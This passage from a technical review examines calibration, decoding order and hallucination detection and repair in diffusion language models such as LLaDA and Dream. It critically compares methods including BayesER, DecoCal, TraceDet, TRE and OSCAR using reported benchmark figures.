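The entropy order is the fairest test of order alone, and its effect on calibration is small. If Dream is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, the entropy order lowered mean confidence by 0.8 to 1.6 points on the five tests other than Sudoku. Its larger reductions in ECE, on HumanEval, GSM8K and Countdown, came mainly from more correct answers. On HumanEval, Dream solved four more of the 164 problems.

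BayesER's further improvement on code and Countdown comes instead from averaging versions of the model that disagree, which flattens the probabilities much as a higher temperature does. On MBPP, BayesER lowered the implied mean confidence from about 87% to 73% with almost no change in accuracy. Jiang and Park do not compare BayesER with temperature scaling, which might lower the ECE as much without ten extra versions of the model.

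They also report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new confidence is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They do report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. BayesER cut it from 0.319 to 0.256 on MBPP, but giving every answer a confidence of 56.7%, the model's accuracy, would score slightly better, at about 0.245. On GSM8K, BayesER scored 0.170, slightly better than the 0.178 from using the model's accuracy on that benchmark as the confidence for every answer.

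Jiang and Park apparently chose the best settings for each test using results on the same problems, which favours BayesER. Its gains were smaller and less consistent with LLaDA.

| LLaDA on | Threshold rule, accuracy | Threshold rule, ECE | BayesER, accuracy | BayesER, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 39.4% | 47.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| HumanEval | 18.3% | 69.1% | 23.2% | 62.8% |
| GSM8K | 76.1% | 17.5% | 75.9% | 16.7% |
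| MATH-500 | 38.0% | 53.7% | 35.4% | 54.6% |
| Sudoku | 85.6% | 9.6% | 85.5% | 9.8% |
| Countdown | 35.1% | 53.7% | 28.8% | 54.1% |

The method also takes longer. Running Dream on HumanEval took 13.4 minutes with the threshold rule, 17 to 22 minutes with one varied layer, and up to 53 minutes with four. Too much variation ruins the output. With four varied layers and the smallest $\lambda$, Dream solved none of 128 MBPP problems.

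### DecoCal: confidence from earlier steps

A prediction can also change from one denoising step to the next. *DecoCal* (Xu, Zhang and Wan, 2026) combines a token's predictions from successive steps into one confidence value. Its decoder fixes the token only once the prediction is stable, and can later hide a token that it fixed too soon.

*Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a numerical example of a similar idea. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.8, so the confidence rule picks "dog". But the prediction of "dog" has changed a lot since earlier steps, and a penalty for this lowers its score to 0.49. The prediction of "car" has been steadier, so its score drops only to 0.54 and the model decodes "car" first.

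The same level of confidence may not be equally reliable at every decoding step. Yuan and colleagues point out that early predictions have little context, while later ones may be overconfident about text that reads well locally but does not fit together as a whole. They recommend measuring ECE separately at different stages of decoding.

Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy with DecoCal than with existing decoding strategies on several models and benchmarks. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the model's confidence is well calibrated, despite the word "calibration" in the method's name. DecoCal also changes more than the order, since it lets the model revise its text.

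### The confidence shortcut

A prediction can be confident and stable but wrong because the model has learned a rule that usually works. *The Confidence Shortcut* demonstrates this by having models add two 32-digit numbers. In a shorter example, 24447 + 35558, the rightmost column produces a carry. The next three columns to the left each add up to 9, so they pass the carry along, and the first digit of the answer is 6. A model that used only 2 + 3 to predict that digit would write 5.

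With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the probability of a chain of $w$ such columns at a given place is $10^{-w}$. A model that uses only a few neighbouring columns is therefore almost always right in training. The confidence rule then lets it fill in the digit at the head of a long chain before it has computed the carry. Starting with the units digit avoids this, because each new digit depends only on its own column and the one just completed.

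The experiment used a tiny masked model trained on 20,000 sums to compare ordinary random masking with two methods, PUMA and PAPL, that fit training to confidence-first decoding. PUMA trains the model on partly filled answers in which the positions it is most confident about are already visible. PAPL gives more weight to blanks where the model already assigns the right token a high probability.

| Training | Ordinary sums, confidence first | Ordinary sums, units first | Chains of 28 or more, confidence first | Chains of 28 or more, units first |
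|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

On ordinary sums, the three models look the same. On long chains, PUMA's error rate is more than ten times that of random masking. Changing the decoding order removes all of PUMA's errors, so its model had learned to add correctly. PAPL's model fails in either order, probably because its training put too little weight on the difficult carries.

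In 751 cases, about a third of those examined, PUMA's model fixed the digit at the head of a chain before any digit in the chain. All 751 digits followed the shortcut, and 310 were wrong.

The base version of LLaDA made the same kind of mistake without any such training. On 200 sums with chains of 28 columns, it solved 91.5% when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, 48.5% in random order, and all of them when it worked right to left, starting from the units digit. In 15 of its 17 failures in confidence order, the digit at the head of the chain was wrong, and LLaDA gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96. Right to left worked best here, so neither ordinary writing order nor confidence order is best for every task.

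Confidence-fitted training can help or hurt, depending on the task. In Sudoku, where filling an easy cell narrows the choices elsewhere, PUMA raised the share of blank cells filled correctly from 62.9% to 75.3%. In Countdown, it lowered the share of valid solutions from 53.0% to 31.7%.

BayesER and DecoCal might not catch this failure, because both detect disagreement and a consistently wrong rule may not produce any. Ten slightly varied versions of a model could all share the shortcut, and the wrong digit could stay the same from step to step until the carry became visible.

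### Questions about facts

None of these experiments tests factual recall the way TriviaQA does. The closest is StrategyQA, where LLaDA scored exactly the same in left-to-right and confidence-first order, while Dream scored much higher in confidence-first order. But StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, and fine-tuning on the test may have taught the models something about its answers.

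*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) compares confidence-first with random unmasking in LLaDA on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It records when the correct answer first appears among the model's provisional guesses, which is often well before the last step. This measures timing rather than accuracy, and with only four options per question, a correct guess can appear early by luck.

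Zhong and colleagues tracked the order in which LLaDA2.0 filled in its answers on a knowledge benchmark, but did not change it. The model tended to fix the structure of a sentence first and finer details later. This could encourage false statements, because once "was born in \_\_\_ in \_\_\_" is in place, the model has to supply a place and a year whether or not it has learned them. A causal model can also start a sentence that requires a fact it hasn't learned, but it has not yet fixed the words after the gap.

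The most direct evidence that order affects false statements still comes from Dimple, whose picture descriptions contained fewer invented objects when it wrote from left to right. However, those descriptions test agreement with an image rather than knowledge. Guo and Tan's experiment tested knowledge, but it increased the number of denoising steps without changing each model's unmasking rule.

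## Detecting and repairing false statements while the text is being written

A masked model predicts each blank many times before it finishes an answer, and several research groups argue that these provisional predictions help to identify factual errors. Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *OSCAR*, where they describe disagreement between decoding orders as a measure of factual uncertainty that causal models lack by design. They use it to find and rewrite doubtful words. The provisional predictions do help to separate false answers from true ones, but causal models supply some of the same information, and none of the studies that test detection on factual questions included a causal model for comparison.

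### What the denoising steps record

At each denoising step, a program can record the most probable token at every position, the entropy of that position's distribution, and which tokens the model unmasks. A causal model produces one distribution per token of its answer, while a masked model with 128 steps produces 128 distributions per position.

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, found three patterns in the records of false answers:

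- Inconsistent guesses: asked which short actor stars in the comedy *Life's Too Short*, the model had "Hugh Mack" in its draft at step 40, "Tom F." at step 43 and "Tom Hardy" at the end. The actor is Warwick Davis.
- Interleaving: asked for the most common blood type, the model mixed A with the correct answer, O, before it settled on A.
- Persistent error: asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, the model had Philadelphia in its draft from step 8 to the end. The capital was New York.

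An error that persists across drafts is hard to tell from a correct answer that the model predicts from the start. And low confidence in an early draft does not necessarily indicate an error. In *CreditDecoding*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that models often predict the right token several steps before they are confident enough to commit to it.

### Detectors that use a single run

TraceDet learns to recognise false answers from the entropy of every position at every step. One small network gives each step $t$ a probability $s_t$ of being kept, and a second network uses the kept steps to predict whether the answer is false. Training minimises

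$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_t\left[s_t\log\frac{s_t}{\tau}+(1-s_t)\log\frac{1-s_t}{1-\tau}\right].$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions about the answer. The second penalises values of $s_t$ that differ from a target share $\tau$, so the detector has to concentrate on part of the record. Training the detector requires answers labelled true or false, but no labels for individual steps.

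Chang and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple choice). The average AUROC was 0.720 for LLaDA and 0.808 for Dream. The best existing method they tried, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, reached 0.632 and 0.698 respectively. Averaging the entropy over the whole record also gave about 0.63 for LLaDA.

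Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, did better on LLaDA without training a detector. Their score adds up the entropy $H_t(i)$ of each token at the step when the model fixes it, and gives later steps more weight:

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\text{ fixed at }t}H_t(i).$$

The average AUROC was 0.827 for LLaDA and 0.811 for Dream. The next table shows how much depends on the choice of tokens.

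| Entropy used to rank LLaDA's answers | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that are still blank | 0.639 | 0.708 | 0.759 |
| Tokens fixed in earlier steps | 0.539 | 0.840 | 0.602 |
| Tokens as the model fixes them, equal weights | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| Tokens as the model fixes them, later steps weighted more | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.790 |

Weighting later steps more heavily adds about one point at most. Weng and colleagues argue that hallucinations tend to form late, when the model fills in specific details. But a decoder that fixes the most confident tokens first leaves the uncertain ones until last, so the decoding rule partly causes the high entropy in late steps. Shah and colleagues found that with random orders, the difference between false and correct positions in factual answers peaked early.

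With equal weights, the score is the sum of each token's entropy when the model writes it. A causal model produces the same quantity when writing left to right. The score's success therefore doesn't show that repeated denoising supplies a signal that causal models lack.

### Why the finished text gives so little away on TriviaQA

These results are compatible with the near-chance AUROC of 0.533 for LLaDA's confidence in its finished TriviaQA answers, because that confidence comes from a pass over the finished text, when most of the information is gone. Tokens fixed in earlier steps gave an AUROC of only 0.539 on TriviaQA, and Chang and colleagues got 0.504 from perplexity with 128 steps and 0.476 with 64.

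The HotpotQA results fit this explanation less well. There, the entropy of tokens fixed earlier ranked answers almost as well as the full TRE score, although perplexity was again near chance (0.493). Weng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Vazhentsev and colleagues made the widest comparison of such scores, using eight tests of question answering, summarising and translation. Their ranking measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a program discards the least certain ones, up to half of them. As before, 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

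| Score | LLaDA-1.5, TriviaQA | LLaDA-1.5, eight tests | Dream, TriviaQA | Dream, eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the final step | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Number of changes in the top guess | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Difference between drafts and final answer | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Confidence at unmasking | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Confidence at unmasking × difference between drafts | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
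| TraceDet (trained) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| DynHD (trained) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Resampling, compared by meaning | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

*DynHD* (2026) describes a detector that learns how uncertainty normally develops for a given question and measures deviations from that path. Although DynHD and TraceDet had up to 1,000 labelled examples from each test, neither beat plain confidence at unmasking on TriviaQA. *DeMTS* (2026), a newer trained detector, also models how the tokens' records depend on one another, but this comparison does not include it.

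The fifth row is the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, called D-CoCoA-L. It multiplies two kinds of uncertainty:

$$u=\left(-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\kappa_i\right)\times\bar D.$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is again the probability of token $i$ when the model fixes it, and $\bar D$ is the average difference in meaning between the drafts and the final text, which a separate small model judges. If two answers both have a first factor of 0.1, but their drafts differ from their final texts by 0.1 and 0.6 on average, their uncertainties are 0.01 and 0.06.

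The drafts are the part of the record that a causal model does not produce in a single run. Using them raised the score on TriviaQA from 0.43 to 0.53 for LLaDA-1.5 but lowered it slightly for Dream. Over all eight tests combined, they helped both models. The additional signal is therefore modest and depends on the task. Counting changes in the top guess works much less well.

A good ranking again did not guarantee good calibration. Vazhentsev and colleagues rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each test. Of the methods they compared this way on LLaDA-1.5, confidence at unmasking had the lowest average ECE (0.14). On TriviaQA, however, its ECE was 0.37, compared with 0.20 for resampling.

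*The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026) tests a finished claim by corrupting it, having a diffusion model reconstruct it and measuring how much its meaning changes. This gave an AUROC of 0.725 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The method checks claims supplied to it and does not use the steps in which a model wrote them.

### OSCAR: eight orders for one answer

OSCAR decodes the same question eight times, each time in a different random order. If $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of runs that end with token $v$ at position $i$, the disagreement there is

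$$H_i=-\sum_v\hat p_i(v)\log_2\hat p_i(v).$$

If six runs have "Canberra" and two have "Sydney", the disagreement is 0.81 bits. If all eight agree, it is zero. The method then repairs one of the answers:

1. Choose the run that agrees best with the others.
2. Flag the fifth of positions with the most disagreement, join neighbouring ones into spans, and add two tokens on each side.
3. If a collection of texts is available, search it with the words of each span and add the best passage to the prompt.
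4. Turn the spans back into blanks and refill them in eight steps, the first by confidence and the rest in random order.

The last part is remasking in the stronger sense, because it lets the model replace tokens it had already set. BayesER and DecoCal also look for unstable predictions, but OSCAR compares finished answers.

Disagreement between orders is less specific to masked models than Shah and colleagues suggest. In the earlier European cities example, one order gave "Paris, France" and another "Rome, Italy", even though the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent. The orders disagreed because both answers were plausible to the model, and sampling a causal model several times would expose the same uncertainty. Comparing outputs position by position also counts differences in wording as factual disagreements. For example, "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital"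 differ at all four positions.

The comparison with trained detectors depends on who marks the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA.

| Detector | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| OSCAR, exact match | 0.764 | 0.818 |
| OSCAR, GPT-4o as judge | 0.865 | 0.857 |

OSCAR beats DynHD only when GPT-4o marks the answers. Shah and colleagues say in one place that the trained detectors' scores are based on exact match and in another that DynHD's scores are based on a judge, so it is unclear which comparison is fair. Before any repair, disagreement alone averaged 0.827 for LLaDA, the same figure Weng and colleagues report from a single run.

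The CommonsenseQA result is also puzzling. Shah and colleagues report that the runs agree almost completely there and that OSCAR changes nothing, yet the AUROC is 0.79 even by exact match. If the runs never disagreed, every answer would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

### Repairs with and without retrieved text

OSCAR raised the share of correct answers on both open-ended tests. F1 here measures the overlap in words with the reference answer.

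| Model and test | Exact match before | Exact match after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 51.0% | 61.4% | 58.2% | 68.9% |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 37.0% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 52.7% |
| LLaDA, CommonsenseQA | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 42.0% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 61.2% |
| Dream, HotpotQA | 30.2% | 37.4% | 38.8% | 46.1% |
| Dream, CommonsenseQA | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

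The average F1 gain in this table is 6.0 points, while Shah and colleagues give 8.3 as their main result. On 500 TriviaQA questions, OSCAR corrected 57 of LLaDA's 245 wrong answers and made 5 correct answers wrong. More than three quarters of the 245 stayed wrong. For 38 of them, all eight runs gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to detect. On HotpotQA, OSCAR corrected 34 of 315 wrong answers, and the runs all gave the same wrong answer for 63.

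A separate test on LLaDA shows how much retrieval contributes.

| Method | Average F1, TriviaQA and HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.7% |
| Ordinary decoding, passage found with the question | 53.5% |
| OSCAR without retrieval | 60.8% |
| OSCAR, passage found with the question | 62.4% |
| OSCAR, passage found for each flagged span | 64.2% |

Of the 12.5-point gain, 9.1 points require no outside text. LLaDA's scores in the previous table average exactly 60.8%, so they apparently exclude retrieval too. Shah and colleagues do not break down the gain this way for Dream.

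Only part of the 9.1 points comes from locating errors. Across the three tests, OSCAR without retrieval gained 6.1 points, while a majority vote at each position gained 2.2. Rewriting random spans gained nothing, so the location matters, but the order of refilling matters just as much. When LLaDA refilled the flagged spans entirely by confidence, the average F1 was 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary decoding. One step by confidence followed by seven in random order gave 69.0%. Shah and colleagues suggest that random order keeps the model from reproducing its first error. That is possible, but random order was usually the worst choice for writing whole answers, and they seem to have chosen the schedule using the same questions on which they report results.

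Shah and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a test of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, and report 41% less hallucinated text. The fifth of positions that their method flagged contained 67% of the false ones, compared with 48% for TraceDet. However, RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in text by other models, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they applied those marks to LLaDA's text.

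### Training on wrong visible tokens

OSCAR needs several runs partly because LLaDA's confidence in a visible token is a poor guide to whether the token is right. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the masked loss, which scores only the predictions for blanks. When the input is "Canberra is \_\_\_ capital", the network also outputs a distribution at the position of "Canberra", but the loss ignores it. Ordinary masked training also never puts "Sydney" in that position and trains the network to predict the correct word.

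To measure the consequences, they took working programs, replaced one to five tokens with others of the same kind (such as "==" with "!="), and kept the versions that failed their tests. When a program had one wrong token, the base version of LLaDA gave that token the lowest probability of any token in 17.8% of cases, and Dream did so in 9.4%. Dream's confidence was on average much lower for wrong tokens than for right ones, but at least one right token usually scored even lower.

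Their remedy replaces each visible token with a random wrong one with probability 0.1 and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z).$$

$\mathcal N$ is the set of replaced positions, $x_i$ the original token, $z$ the damaged text and $\lambda=0.1$. Suppose "Sydney" has replaced "Canberra" in the text, and the network gives "Sydney" probability 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.01. The loss at that position is then 4.6 before weighting. To reduce it, the network has to move probability from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

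Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaDA on the same code for 2,000 steps, one with each loss. To repair a program, they turned every token with a probability of 0.9 or less back into a blank and predicted it again.

| LLaDA-8B, one wrong token | Wrong token has lowest confidence | Programs repaired, one round | Programs repaired, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
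| Ordinary masked loss | 15.2% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| With wrong visible tokens | 60.8% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

The first column covers one of the four sets of programs, which is why LLaDA's base score differs slightly from the 17.8% above. Only the training objective differs between the last two rows, so the difference in their scores is good evidence that the ordinary loss leaves out a signal the network can learn. At wrong positions, the retrained model gave the visible token an average probability of 0.19 and its own top prediction 0.87, so it had learned to predict a specific replacement. The lead almost disappeared after four rounds, partly because the model began to insert formatting marks that made the scoring program read some answers as empty.

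Random replacements are easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong tokens from the base model's five most probable predictions instead of at random, about half of the lead in finding the error remained. None of the models could repair their own incorrect programs, which typically differed from the reference solution by dozens of tokens. Refilling blanks also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it cannot replace a two-token name with a four-token one.

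Some diffusion models overwrite visible tokens directly instead of hiding them first. Their training usually covers every position, including visible tokens that are already correct. When Zhang and colleagues added correct tokens to the loss for a smaller model, fewer of its programs were correct after four rounds of remasking (18.2%) than after one (20.4%). The model had become confident at more positions, so fewer errors fell below the confidence threshold for remasking. The result is tentative because each version was trained only once.

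Nobody has yet tested this training on factual questions, but results from DiffusionGemma hint that it could help. DiffusionGemma learns from texts with random tokens in place of blanks, so its input contains visible wrong tokens throughout training. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that its final-step probabilities scored 0.40 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.05 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.15 for Dream. However, DiffusionGemma is also a larger model from a different developer, so its training objective may not explain the higher score. Even with this training, a network can only reject "Sydney" on these grounds if it has learned that the capital is Canberra.

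### Costs and the missing causal model

Scores from a single run take very little computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues counted how many trillions of arithmetic operations each method adds when LLaDA-1.5 writes one answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at unmasking | no extra passes | no extra passes |
| D-CoCoA-L | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Resampling, compared by meaning | 94.9 | 1,870 |

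OSCAR does roughly eight times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding, but Shah and colleagues measured only 1.3 times the running time and 1.67 times the memory, because the hardware processes all eight runs together. A causal model can also process eight samples together, so the short running time is not an advantage of diffusion.

All the resampling in these studies of factual questions uses diffusion models, mostly masked ones. Shah and colleagues found that OSCAR ranked LLaDA's TriviaQA answers far better than a resampling method (an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.59). But Vazhentsev and colleagues found that resampling scored best for LLaDA-1.5 on the same test, so the OSCAR comparison probably used a weak version. The plain token probabilities of two causal models, Qwen and Llama, had already given AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.84 on TriviaQA, from one run with no extra computation. The prompts and marking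 differed from those used for LLaDA, but these scores are as high as most of LLaDA's results with specialised detectors.

The only direct comparison with a causal model is on code repair. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano correct programs with one wrong token. It repaired 79% of them when it wrote only the edits, which took a median of 30 sequential passes. Dream repaired 78% and the retrained LLaDA 73%, with two passes each. Each Dream or LLaDA pass recomputes the whole text, so fewer passes do not mean less computation. The models also differ in much more than their decoding.

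A fair test would give Dream and Qwen the same factual questions, retrieved text, grading and amount of compute. Each model could use the compute to resample or to rewrite doubtful passages. The test would need to measure both how well each model's uncertainty separates its correct answers from its wrong ones and how many false statements remain after repair.
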